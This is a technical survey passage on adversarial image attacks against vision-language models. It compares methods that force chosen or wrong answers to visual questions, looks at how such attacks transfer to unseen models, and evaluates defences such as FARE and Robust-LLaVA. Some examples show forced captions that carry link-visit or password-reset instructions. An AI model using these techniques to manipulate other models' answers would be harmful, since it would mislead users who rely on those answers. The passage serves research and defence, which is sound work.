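For each image, Wang and colleagues optimised the attack on one question, then tested it on five rewordings of that question and five questions unrelated to the image. The table gives the exact-match success rates on the VLGuard images, averaged over five target answers.

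| Attack | LLaVA-1.5, reworded | LLaVA-1.5, unrelated | InternVL-2.5, reworded | InternVL-2.5, unrelated | Qwen2.5-VL, reworded | Qwen2.5-VL, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token loss, signed steps | 52.0% | 23.8% | 34.1% | 3.5% | 12.2% | 1.6% |
| Token loss, Adam | 51.2% | 8.6% | 3.5% | 0.1% | 15.0% | 0.3% |
| Attention Hijacking | 86.0% | 67.4% | 97.1% | 95.7% | 79.0% | 66.2% |

An attack that works for one question may fail for another. The Adam attack made InternVL-2.5 output the exact target in 94.4% of cases with the original question, but in only 3.5% when the question was reworded.

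Attention Hijacking also varies the question during optimisation and shrinks its steps over time, so the attention penalty may not account for all of its success. Wang and colleagues removed each part in turn, using InternVL-2.5 and the target "Sorry, I cannot assist with it". Without the penalty, success on reworded questions was still 90.7%, but on unrelated ones it fell from 99.6% to 14.0%. Without the varied questions, success stayed above 95% on both. The penalty therefore matters most when the new question is unrelated to the original. The main comparison does not include CroPA, so it remains unclear which of the two methods is better.

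A refusal is a clever target for this kind of attack because a model that declined all three questions about the street might only look overcautious, while one that answered "unknown" or "metaphor" to all of them would look broken. Luo and colleagues also point to a defensive use, in which people alter their own photographs so that a model can't extract an address or other personal details.

### Wrong answers to unknown questions

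The attack in Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), *QAVA*, gives up control over the answer and only tries to make every answer wrong. It targets a component of InstructBLIP called the Q-Former, which condenses the image into 32 vectors for the language model, guided by the question. If *q* stands for these vectors, the attack solves

maximise Σᵢ ‖*q*(*x* + δ, *Q*ᵢ) − *q*(*x*, *Q*ᵢ)‖²  subject to  max |δᵢ| ≤ ε∞

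The questions are drawn at random from the VQA dataset and usually have nothing to do with the photograph. Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested altered versions of 32 photographs with 50 questions each, with changes limited to 8/255. Using ten random questions, the attack lowered InstructBLIP's accuracy score from 78.00 to 44.85. An ordinary attack that used all 50 test questions lowered it to 42.41 but took about 20 times as long.

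Even one random question lowered the score to 45.70. Zhang, Xie and colleagues say they have no good explanation for why unrelated questions work. The 32 vectors may contain much of the same information about the image whatever the question, so disrupting them for one question would disrupt them for most others. An attack through the whole language model supports this, because it only lowered the score to 54.53 with 25 random questions.

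The score fell from 94.29 to 73.83 on yes/no questions, and much further, from 66.98 to 22.11, on questions in the "other" category. A model that gets no useful information from the image can still answer yes/no questions correctly by chance. Comparing these scores with the model's scores on a blank image would help show how much the attack does beyond hiding the photograph's contents.

This objective does not require the wrong answers to be consistent with each other. The published example is a photograph of a little girl wearing shoes and a blue hat, with no fire hydrant in the picture. After the attack, the model answers that she has nothing on her feet, that her hat is green and that there is one fire hydrant. For the street photograph, the model might answer that the light is blue, which any user would find strange.

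### Answers that fit a different scene

Answers stay consistent if the attacker makes the model treat the photograph as another one. For a target photograph *x*ₜ, the condition is

*f*(*x* + δ, *Q*) = *f*(*x*ₜ, *Q*)  for every question *Q*

An attacker can't check every question, but can copy the target photograph's features, as Chaturvedi and Garain do in Mimic and Fool.

In one example, an altered black square made N2NMN give the target photograph's answers to three questions: there were four hands, the place was a school, and the photo was not recent. For the original black square, the model answered that there was one hand, the place was a kitchen, and the photo was recent.

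Copying the features takes one optimisation per image, no matter how many questions are asked about it. Starting from the photograph of a tray of food, this took 36.5 seconds, while Xu and colleagues' attack took 8.77 seconds per question. Copying is therefore faster for five or more questions, but it added about twice as much noise.

The 72.8% success rate from that starting photograph counts each question separately. If success on each question were independent, three questions in a row would all get the intended answer 39% of the time. Failures probably cluster on images whose features the attack copied badly, so the true figure for three questions should be between 39% and 73%.

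Image networks usually discard a lot of detail, but the copying also works on one that doesn't. Chaturvedi and Garain tested it on i-RevNet, an image classifier designed so that the original picture can be recovered exactly from its features. The attack succeeded for 99 of 100 target images with changes of at most 5 brightness levels per pixel value, and for 86 with changes of at most 2. Two different pictures can't have identical features in such a network, but their features can be close enough to get the same answer.

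The attacker also has to accept everything else in the target photograph. If the only available picture of a red light shows an empty pavement, the model will answer that there are no people, and a user standing in the street can see that the answer is wrong.

### Editing the object first

*Replace-then-Perturb* (Jang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by making the target picture from the source photograph. For the street, the method would work as follows.

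1. A segmentation model finds the pixels that belong to the traffic light, given a short description of it.
2. An inpainting model, which fills a gap in a picture according to a text instruction, replaces them with a red light.
3. The attack alters the original photograph until the image encoder's features match those of the edited picture.

The third step copies features again, but the target is now a picture edited to differ from the source in one object. The edited picture is only a guide, and the user receives the original photograph with faint noise.

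Jang and colleagues compare Replace-then-Perturb with a simpler attack that moves a single summary vector of the image towards the words for the new object. That vector does not record the object's position or surroundings. In one test, the simpler attack was meant to turn the number "31" into a safety helmet, but the model also reported a person's head, presumably because helmets usually appear on heads. In another, it was meant to turn a phone into boxing gloves, but the model still described the man as concentrating on his phone. Replace-then-Perturb avoided both errors.

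To measure this more widely, Jang and colleagues built a dataset of 100 photographs and 1,001 questions. The answer should change with the edited object for 499 of the questions and stay the same for the other 502. Five vision-language models supplied reference answers for both the original and the edited picture. An attack scored a point on a question if the attacked model's answer was at least as close to the edited picture's reference answer as to the original's.

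The attacks on LLaVA-1.5, with a limit of 16/255, scored as follows on the questions whose answers should change. A language model measured closeness by comparing meaning, with a majority vote over the five sets of reference answers.

| Attack | Score |
|---|---|
| Match the words for the new object | 43.1% |
| Match the edited picture, same optimiser | 48.9% |
| Match the edited picture, Jang and colleagues' optimiser | 63.5% |

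These scores count an answer as a success if it lies closer to the second reference or ties, even if the answer is wrong, so they are not success rates in the usual sense. Even the weakest attack scored 23% at a limit of 4/255, so the floor is well above zero. In the table, editing the picture accounts for only about six of the 20 points gained. The rest comes from the optimiser, which applies random rotations, flips and resizing, and pushes the features away from those of the original photograph.

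Pushing them away hurts performance on the questions whose answers should stay the same. All three attacks had nearly identical similarity scores on these questions, so Jang and colleagues ranked the attacks question by question. Matching the edited picture with the plain optimiser came first on average, their own optimiser second and the word-matching attack last. An objective that rewards distance from the original photograph is poorly suited to an attack that should leave most of it unchanged.

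### One changed answer and the rest preserved

*ADVEDM* (2025), a study of attacks on robots that plan with vision-language models, treats preservation as an explicit constraint. If *D*ᵢ is the model's description of object *i* before the attack and *D*ᵢ′ the description afterwards, the problem for a target object *t* is

minimise sim(*D*ₜ′, *D*ₜ)  subject to  sim(*D*ᵢ′, *D*ᵢ) > *s* for every other object *i*, and ‖δ‖₂ < ε

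where sim measures similarity and *s* is a threshold. As written, this only moves the target object's description away from the truth. To force a chosen answer *t* to a question *Q*₀, an attacker could instead solve

minimise −ln *p*(*t* | *x* + δ, *Q*₀) + λ · (change in everything unrelated to *Q*₀)

In *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) found a practical way to measure the second part. They use a Q-Former, whose 32 output vectors tend to pick up different aspects of an image. At each step, their attack finds the three vectors most similar to the target text. It penalises the squared change in the other 29, while three further losses pull the image towards the target text. In one example, the target is to turn a brown house red. The vector closest to "red" moves towards that word, while the one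 closest to "snowsuit", which a boy in the picture is wearing, hardly changes.

The test uses photographs from GQA, a dataset of questions about everyday scenes. Each photograph has one target question, for which GPT-4o wrote a false answer, and one unrelated question about a different region. Cao and colleagues kept only the 1,065 cases in which all five tested models answered both questions correctly before the attack. This removes two common ambiguities, because no model was already giving the false answer, and any answer to the unrelated question that the attack left unchanged was correct.

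Cao and colleagues made the images with a limit of 8/255, using a Q-Former and its image encoder but without access to the rest of the tested models. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of target questions that got the false answer, and the second is the percentage of unrelated questions that the model still answered correctly.

| Attack | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | LLaVA-NeXT |
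|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SU | 57 / 80 | 49 / 81 | 46 / 69 | 42 / 74 | 38 / 82 |
| BSR | 63 / 80 | 51 / 81 | 49 / 70 | 43 / 73 | 40 / 80 |
| MF-it | 70 / 70 | 59 / 80 | 59 / 70 | 47 / 75 | 40 / 78 |
| MF-ii | 64 / 72 | 58 / 77 | 57 / 66 | 46 / 71 | 39 / 81 |
| Chain-of-Attack | 82 / 61 | 77 / 70 | 65 / 66 | 61 / 65 | 52 / 74 |
| New attack, no penalty | 83 / 81 | 83 / 80 | 67 / 71 | 66 / 75 | 54 / 82 |
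| New attack, with penalty | 83 / 85 | 86 / 86 | 67 / 74 | 65 / 77 | 52 / 83 |

SU and BSR come from image classification. MF-it matches the image to the target text, MF-ii matches it to a picture generated from that text, and Chain-of-Attack also tracks how the image's caption changes during the search.

On BLIP-2, Chain-of-Attack forced the target answer nearly as often as the new attack, but it also spoiled 39% of the unrelated answers, which is why the second figure matters. The new attack keeps most of its advantage in preserving unrelated answers even without the penalty. Adding the penalty raises the second figure by one to six points, and least on LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT, which don't contain a Q-Former.

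An attacker with this aim needs both results on the same image. The two separate percentages don't show how often that happened, but they do limit the possible range. On BLIP-2, the new attack with the penalty must have achieved both in at least 68% of cases, even if its failures never overlapped. Chain-of-Attack can't have achieved both in more than 61%. On LLaVA-NeXT, the possible ranges overlap, so the comparison is less certain.

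Checking one unrelated question is also a weak test of whether an attack preserves other answers. If each unrelated answer on BLIP-2 independently had an 85% chance of staying the same, all five answers to a set of five questions would stay the same only 44% of the time. Some answers may change because of the noise itself, since Rosenfeld and colleagues found that even a small shift or crop changes a few percent of answers.

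The GQA test also leaves out follow-up questions about the changed object. A model that called the light red could then say that the cars needn't stop and still pass, as long as it counted the people correctly. Jang and colleagues' dataset does include questions whose answers should change together, but it scores the answers by similarity, which can reward a wrong one. To find out whether a user could catch the attack by asking more questions, a study would need to ask several questions about each photograph, some whose answers should change and some whose answers should stay the same, and count an attack as successful only if the model gave the intended answer to all of them.

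## Success on models the attacker cannot inspect

A targeted image *x*\* transfers from a source model *f*ₛ, on which the attacker made it, to a victim *f*ᵥ, which the attacker can't inspect, if both give the target answer to the same question:

*f*ₛ(*x*\*, *Q*) = *y*ᵗ  and  *f*ᵥ(*x*\*, *Q*) = *y*ᵗ

Many studies only require the victim to make a mistake, so two transfer rates can count very different events.

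### Why a chosen answer transfers less readily

Suppose the source and victim models both give "green" a logit of 5, "yellow" 4 and "red" 1 on the original image. On the source model, the perturbation lowers "green" by 3 and raises "red" by 5, so the model answers "red" with a logit of 6. If the perturbation changes the victim's logits by half as much, "green" falls to 3.5 and "red" rises to 3.5, which leaves "yellow" highest at 4. The victim's answer is now wrong, but it isn't the "red" that the attacker wanted.

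When an adversarial image has a weaker effect on the unseen model than on the model it was made for, it is more likely to cause an error, which can be any wrong answer, than to produce the target answer. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* found that targeted images made for one image classifier almost never produced the target label on another, and that making each image for several classifiers at once worked better.

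*SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports how often the same attacks fooled a vision-language model and how often they produced the target output. When the attack used only its text term, the rates were 67.7% and 27.6% on LLaVA, and 91.1% and 48.2% on UniDiffuser. With all four terms of the objective, the rates on LLaVA rose to 99.6% and 96.4%. Transferring a chosen output is therefore harder than fooling the model, but a better attack can remove most of the difference.

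### From MCB to N2NMN and back

Xu and colleagues took the images made for the Gold set, where the attack had succeeded every time, and tried each one on the other VQA model. Of the 100 images made for MCB, 79 also worked on N2NMN, and 60 of the 100 made for N2NMN worked on MCB. Earlier results on classifiers had given them reason to expect little transfer.

They attribute this to the ResNet-152 image features that both models use, since a perturbation that changes the features for one model also changes them for the other.

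However, identical features don't guarantee identical answers, as the 21 and 40 failures show. The attack only has to change the features in a way that affects the source model's later layers, and the victim's later layers may respond less. With 100 images, chance could move each rate by eight to ten points, so the 19-point gap between the two directions of transfer is probably real. The features are the same in both directions, so something else must cause the gap. One possible reason is that the images made for MCB ended with higher adversarial probabilities, which could fall further before the target answer was no longer ranked first.

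Another possible explanation is that both models learned similar links between image features and answers because both were trained on the VQA dataset. Xu and colleagues had no pair of models with the same training data but different image features, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### Testing the shared-features explanation

*VQAttack* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a controlled test, but only for untargeted attacks. It attacked five VQA models trained first on large collections of captioned images and then on VQA data. The attack uses a pre-trained source model to push the features of the altered input away from those of the original, and makes it harder for that model to fill in the correct answer when it is missing from a sentence. It alters the image and also replaces words in the question with synonyms.

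The test used 6,000 image-question pairs from version 2.0 of the VQA dataset that all five models had answered correctly. The table gives the share of wrong answers after the attack, first with one of the other four models as the source, and then with the victim's own pre-trained version.

| Victim | Source: another model | Source: own pre-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 13–22% | 79% |
| ALBEF | 30–58% | 75% |
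| TCL | 28–61% | 76% |
| VLMO-Base | 26–47% | 75% |
| VLMO-Large | 26–31% | 62% |

Sharing most of the network raised the success rate for every victim. The changed questions don't explain this, because an older attack that alters only the image showed the same pattern, with 42–61% success on shared networks and 8–38% on different ones. (One of the low figures for VLMO-Large may be a copying error, since the results for two different source models are identical for six of the seven attacks.)

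This is good evidence that shared structure helps an error transfer. But a model and its pre-trained version share much more than an image encoder, including the parts that process the question and combine it with the image. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, point more specifically to the encoder. They conclude from experiments with LLaVA that adversarial changes do their damage mainly through the image features, even when the attacker also optimises through the language model.

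#### A shared encoder with little transfer

By contrast, CroPA, the attack that forces one answer to many prompts, rarely succeeds on models other than the one used to make the images. Luo and colleagues report success rates near zero between models with significantly different architectures, and around 10% between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. Their detailed figures for that pair are slightly lower, at 8% for images made on BLIP-2 and tested on InstructBLIP, and 6% for the reverse. On VQA questions alone, the pair's rates range from 0% to 5%. The attack averaged 86% when images were both made and tested on BLIP-2.

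BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP probably used the same image encoder. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) lists EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 as the encoder for both, though its version of BLIP-2 has a different language model from the version Luo and colleagues used. If sharing an encoder were enough, this pair should have shown far more transfer.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) divides transfer into two steps. The perturbation must first change the output of the victim's encoder, and that change must then pass through the rest of the victim and alter its text. Sharing an encoder between the attacker's model and the victim is enough for the first step, but the second can still fail.

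Their measurements suggest that a lot can change in the second step. They compared the fifth of an image's patches that mattered most to the encoder CLIP ViT-L/14 with the fifth that mattered most to LLaVA-1.5. (CLIP encoders learn from pairs of images and captions.) The overlap, meaning the patches in both sets divided by the patches in either, averaged 0.112, while two randomly chosen fifths would overlap by about 0.111. This is despite LLaVA-1.5 using CLIP ViT-L/14 as its encoder, according to *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack*. By this measure, knowing which regions stand out to an encoder barely helps predict which regions the full model uses when it writes.

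The choice of target probably also affects whether an attack works on other models. Xu and colleagues' Gold targets were plausible answers about visible things, such as a one-way sign. If the altered image's features resemble those of a one-way sign, any model that has learned to recognize such features may give that answer. CroPA forces the answer "unknown", which doesn't correspond to any particular object. An image can produce that answer by exploiting how one language model turns features into words, but this may not work on another, and BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP use different language models (OPT-2.7B and Vicuna-7B).

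The shared-features explanation therefore seems right in a narrower form, in which shared features help to transfer a change in what the picture appears to show but help much less with an arbitrary phrase. This is an inference from experiments that also differ in their models, bounds and questions. A direct test would compare targets such as "one-way" and "unknown" on the same images, using several models that share an encoder but have different language models.

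### Similar content on ten newer models

*Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* tests how well its attack, SAGA, transfers to models whose encoders the attacker doesn't use. SAGA moves the image's features towards those of a target sentence in three CLIP encoders at once. Its new element is the order in which it changes the image's regions.

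An open model first provides an attention map of the source image. SAGA begins with the regions that receive the most attention and then moves to the next ones. Since attention weights add up to one, any attention that one region loses goes to the others. Let *m* be the share of attention on the attacked region and Δ the amount it loses. If the attack leaves the raw scores elsewhere unchanged, a region with share *r* gains

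*r* · Δ / (1 − *m*)

For example, if the attacked region's share falls from 0.4 to 0.2, a region with a share of 0.15 gains 0.05, while one with 0.03 gains only 0.01. The regions with the next-largest shares gain the most and become the next places to attack. Measured gains correlated with this prediction at 0.41, so the rule describes a real tendency but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

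The test used 1,000 photographs and a perturbation limit of 16/255. The target for each photograph was the caption of another photograph chosen at random. Each model described the altered image, and the attack succeeded if a judge model scored the description's similarity to the target caption above 0.5. The first five models in the table are closed, and the other five are open.

| Model | Best earlier attack | SAGA |
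|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini | 36% | 42% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 45% | 59% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 65% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42% | 46% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 53% | 57% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 62% | 65% |

The attention map explains only part of SAGA's lead. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack succeeded 51.8% of the time when it started with the most attended regions, 47.2% with random ones and 46.2% with the least attended. Even starting with the least attended regions clearly beat the earlier attacks on that model. Moving between regions mattered more, since SAGA's average success over four models fell from 49% to 35% when it stayed on a single highly attended region.

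These rates depend heavily on the judge's threshold. A score between 0.5 and 0.7 means two descriptions share a subject but differ in perspective or leave out details. The average over the same four models was 68% with a threshold of 0.3, 36% with 0.7 and 19% with 0.8. The corresponding figures for the earlier attacks are less reliable. One attack supposedly succeeded on GPT-5 mini 24% of the time with a threshold of 0.3 and 35% with 0.5, which is impossible for the same set of scores because a higher threshold can't increase the number of successes.

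The results show that an attacker can transfer rough content without the victim's exact encoder. LLaVA-1.5's encoder belongs to the CLIP family but is not one of the three that SAGA used. The attack did slightly better on GPT-4.1, whose encoder is not public, than on LLaVA-1.5. Encoders trained on similar data may well represent images in similar ways, and a perturbation that works on three of them is less likely to depend on quirks of any one.

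Success also depended heavily on the choice of attack, with rates on GPT-4.1 ranging from 1% to 68% across the five attacks tested. A low transfer rate for a single attack, such as CroPA, is therefore weak evidence that two models have little in common. Luo and colleagues themselves suggest combining CroPA with existing techniques for transfer between models.

None of this tests whether a particular answer to a particular question transfers, because the models only wrote descriptions. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* includes VQA. It reuses images optimised for classification and measures how often models report the target object as part of the scene. When asked which objects were present, models reported the target on average 23.4% of the time for ordinary images and 47.3% for infrared ones. However, the attack uses a visible printed logo rather than a faint, bounded perturbation.

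### Working from the output text alone

Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, query the victim model directly, so their attack does not need to transfer from another model. The attack, HardPatch, uses only the model's text output, without probabilities or gradients.

The attack divides the image into 49 square patches and blanks out each one in turn to find where a change affects the answer most. It then replaces the most sensitive patch with noise and tries small random variations of that noise. As a crude substitute for the gradient, it uses the variations that bring the answer closer to the target text to choose the direction of the next step. If one patch isn't enough, the attack adds another, up to a maximum of four.

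The patches visibly change up to 8% of the picture. Ai and colleagues argue that this is less intrusive than noise over the whole image, which needed a limit of 64/255 to do about as well in their tests. They state a limit of 16/255 for most experiments, but it is unclear how that limit applies to a patch that replaces the original content entirely. Like the small white square on a dark background, such patches can stay within Xu and colleagues' bound of 20. If noise over the full brightness range replaces a plain grey area, one patch gives an RMSE of about 10.5 and four give about 21.

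Ai and colleagues define a targeted success as an exact match between the model's output and the target text, but their main results are average similarities between the two. The averages below are for VQA on ordinary photographs with the target "unknown".

| Model | Unaltered image | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 0.447 | 0.827 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.463 | 0.872 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.436 | 0.880 |
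| InstructBLIP | 0.508 | 0.844 |

An average score of 0.88 doesn't mean that the model output "unknown" 88% of the time, because ordinary answers already score between 0.4 and 0.5. Blanking out patches without optimising any noise left the score at about 0.46 to 0.48, so the attack does more than hide part of the picture.

The attack stops early once the similarity passes 0.8. The average similarity was 0.759 on GPT-4V and 0.772 on Claude 3.5, both closed models, so on many images the attack must have used all four patches without reaching 0.8.

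The 150 queries per attack that Ai and colleagues report are also hard to reconcile with their settings, which specify 200 random variations at every step. If each variation needs its own query, a single step would exceed the reported total, even without the 49 queries used to rank the patches.

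## Defences and how far they hold

A defence can stop an attacker from getting the chosen answer without helping the user. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a green traffic light so that the model will answer "red". If a defended model answers "a bicycle", the attack has failed, but the user doesn't learn that the light is green.

Let *y* be the correct answer to the question *Q*, and *t* a different answer that the attacker wants. The model is robust to this targeted attack if

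*f*(*x*′, *Q*) ≠ *t*  for every image *x*′ within the bound

Robust accuracy requires more. It is the share of questions for which

*f*(*x*′, *Q*) = *y*  for every image *x*′ within the bound

A model that meets the second condition also meets the first, but the reverse isn't true. For example, a model that answers "unknown" to every question can't be made to answer "red", but its robust accuracy is close to zero. MCB's language prior protected it in much the same way when the target answer to a "why" question was "playing wii" and MCB mostly answered "yes" instead.

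On VQA, studies of defences mostly measure accuracy, so any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker. When they test attacks that aim for a specific text, they usually use captioning.

### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training exposes a model to altered images while it is still learning. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, write it as a problem with two nested parts:

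min over θ of the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε∞ of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *L* is a loss such as cross-entropy, and the average runs over the training examples. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. In practice, training repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of images with their correct answers.
2. Alter each image with a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) that raise the loss of the correct answer.
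3. Update the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images.

Each new batch of altered images targets the updated model, so learning to resist one fixed set of perturbations is not enough.

Adversarial training can change which pixels a model relies on. Suppose a linear unit with weights of 1 can separate two classes using either 1,000 pixel values that differ between the classes by 100 brightness levels, or 100,000 values that differ by one level. Either set gives a difference of 100,000 in the output. An attacker who may change each value by up to 8 levels can shift the output by only 8,000 if the unit uses the first set, but by 800,000 if it uses the second. Training on the worst case therefore favours the first set.

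Adversarial training with ten inner steps needs about eleven gradient computations per update instead of one. Researchers have therefore often trained only the image encoder of large vision-language models this way.

### FARE and the image encoder

An early method, TeCoA, trains the CLIP encoder on altered ImageNet photographs so that it still matches each one most closely to a caption naming its class. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out two drawbacks. The training uses only ImageNet's class names, so it can distort the features of everything else. It also compares only the direction of the feature vectors, although models such as LLaVA also use their length.

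Their alternative, FARE, needs no labels or captions. If φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one, FARE solves

min over φ of the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε∞ of ‖φ(*x* + δ) − φ₀(*x*)‖² ]

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) explains that FARE's inner step looks for image changes that distort the original features, and its outer step teaches the encoder to preserve those features. Because the new features stay close to the old ones, the encoder can replace the original in LLaVA without retraining the language model. FARE took two passes through ImageNet and about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

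The table gives the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B with different encoders on version 2.0 of the VQA dataset (VQAv2). The bound in the first column is the one used in training.

| Encoder | No attack | ε∞ = 2/255 | ε∞ = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 63.2% | 41.0% | 31.7% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% |

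FARE was more accurate than TeCoA on unaltered images here, but TeCoA was slightly more accurate under attack. The attack sequence included some targeted attacks, but only as another way to produce wrong answers, so these figures measure lost accuracy.

Schlarmann and colleagues separately tested attacks that force a model to output chosen text, using image captioning. In one example, the attack made LLaVA with its original encoder caption a photo of a busy street with an instruction to visit a link. With TeCoA, LLaVA didn't produce the link, but it described the image as a black and white photo of a crowd. Even before the attack, it had placed the people in a parking lot. With FARE, the caption was "A busy street with many people and cars" both before and after the attack.

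Only the encoders trained at 4/255 fully resisted these targeted attacks. FARE could therefore block the forced captions but still lose more than half of its correct VQA answers at the same bound. The tasks differ, but the gap makes sense because an attacker must control every token to force a whole sentence and may need only one wrong word to spoil a short answer.

### Larger changes and a new encoder

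Malik and colleagues ran targeted caption attacks with perturbation bounds of 4/255 and 8/255. They used 25 photographs and three target sentences, including a request to reset a password, and ran each attack for 10,000 iterations. LLaVA with its original encoder produced the target sentence in nearly all cases. Using the FARE encoder gave partial protection at 4/255, but most attacks succeeded at 8/255.

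The partial protection at 4/255 is weaker than the full resistance reported in 2024. The newer study retrained FARE for images of 336 by 336 pixels instead of 224 by 224. The larger images give the attacker more than twice as many values to change, which may explain some of the difference.

Malik and colleagues trained their own models, which suppressed the targeted attacks at both bounds and still wrote good captions. The test was small, with 75 attempts at each bound, and it didn't include attacks that force a chosen answer to a question.

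Their approach drops FARE's requirement that the new features resemble CLIP's. They start with an encoder already adversarially trained on a very large collection of images and captions, then train LLaVA's connecting layer and language model to use its features. This version is called Align. A second version, Align+AT, also uses adversarial images while the model learns to follow instructions. They make each of these images with three steps of PGD, at a bound of 4/255, using gradients from the whole model.

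Their VQAv2 results come from 500 images and untargeted attacks, so they again concern lost accuracy.

| Model | No attack | Single attack, 4/255 | Single attack, 8/255 | Attack sequence, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 75.46% | 28.40% | 26.34% | 0% |
| LLaVA with FARE | 67.10% | 40.94% | 35.72% | 19.12% |
| Align | 72.38% | 57.82% | 45.26% | 37.60% |
| Align+AT | 67.64% | 57.48% | 46.54% | 42.78% |

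The attack sequence uses several correct answers in turn, then attacks the surviving images again at higher numerical precision. Align+AT is more than twice as accurate as FARE under this sequence and performs about as well on unaltered images.

On unaltered images, Align is about 3 points less accurate than ordinary LLaVA, and Align+AT is almost 8 points less accurate. Malik and colleagues describe the loss from the additional adversarial training as minimal, and it averages 2.4 points across their four VQA datasets. On VQAv2, however, the training lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 4.7 points, while raising it by 5.2 points against the attack sequence and hardly at all against the single attacks. The extra training therefore improves average accuracy only when nearly half or more of all images carry the strongest attack.

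The same training failed when it started from the ordinary CLIP encoder. Average accuracy on unaltered VQA images fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and the attack sequence still reduced accuracy to zero. If the encoder's features already contain the attacker's changes, the language model may learn to rely less on the image. When training started from the robust encoder, VQAv2 accuracy against the attack sequence was 42.8% if the encoder was left unchanged and 39.2% if it was trained as well.

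### How strong was the attack?

Robust accuracy depends on the worst image within the bound, but an attack finds only some of the images that make the model fail. Measured accuracy is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower it. At a bound of 8/255, undefended LLaVA scored 26.34% against one attack and 0% against another. The weaker attack pushes the model away from only one correct answer, so if it suppresses "couch", the model may say "sofa" and still get credit.

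Two studies that used ordinary PGD report much higher accuracy for undefended models. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) uses that accuracy as a baseline for its defence, while *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) compares two undefended models. The table shows VQAv2 accuracy for undefended LLaVA-1.5 at a perturbation limit of 2/255.

| Study | Model size | No attack | After attack |
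|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues | 7B | 74.5% | 2.9% |
| Xu, Luo and Liu | 7B | 86.2% | 44.5% |
| Xu, Luo and Liu | 13B | 88.6% | 59.3% |
| Fox and colleagues | 13B | 87.4% | 80.4% |

The smaller model appears either highly vulnerable or fairly robust, depending on who attacked it. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues also found that undefended LLaVA kept only 4.3% at this bound, so the low figure isn't an isolated result.

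Scoring explains part of the difference. Fox and colleagues accept an answer if it contains any of the human answers or appears inside one, so "no" would count as correct when someone had answered "snow". Their attack also used only five steps at 2/255.

#### LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision

Fox and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5-13B with Llama 3.2 Vision on 500 VQAv2 questions. Their attacks were untargeted, so the table shows only how much accuracy each model kept.

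| ε∞ | LLaVA | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

They conclude that Llama was more robust in this setup because it lost fewer points, particularly under the largest changes. At 128/255, LLaVA lost 20.0 points and Llama lost 5.4, but at 2/255 the losses were almost identical, at 7.0 and 6.6 points. Llama also started with much lower accuracy, and as a share of that starting accuracy, it lost more than LLaVA at every bound up to 16/255.

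Llama's starting score is doubtful. Fox and colleagues measured a lower score than the 75.2% Meta reports on VQAv2, and they think their own prompts or image processing probably caused most of the gap. If the model often failed because of its prompt, we can learn little from its results about how it handles altered images.

The attack also failed to find many images that would have fooled the models. Every image allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 128/255, so worst-case accuracy can't rise as the bound grows, yet Llama's measured accuracy rose from 33.0% at 8/255 to 37.4% at 128/255. At 255/255, the attacker could replace the photograph with any other picture, and LLaVA still answered 51.4% of the questions correctly. The two models' results differ, but these tests can't establish which model is harder to attack.

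### Attacks that know about the defence

Testing a defence on images made to attack the undefended model can overstate how well it works, because other images may be much more effective against the defended model. Malik and colleagues provide a clear example with FARE. LLaVA with FARE scored 66.3% on VQAv2 at 8/255 when tested on images made for LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder, practically the same as on unaltered images. Its score was 22.6% on images made for FARE itself.

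An adaptive attack is designed to account for the defence. Against an adversarially trained model, the ordinary white-box attack is already mostly adaptive, because the defence is in the model's parameters and the gradient passes through them. The attack needs more careful design when the defence processes the image or question before the model answers, especially if the processing is random.

The standard approach is expectation over transformations, which optimises the image against many random versions of the defence:

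max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε∞ of the average over *r* of *L*(*f*(*x* + δ, *Q*; *r*), *y*)

Here *r* is the defence's random choice, such as a sample of noise. A targeted attack would instead minimise the average loss of the target answer. Averaging favours changes that work against most versions of the defence rather than just one.

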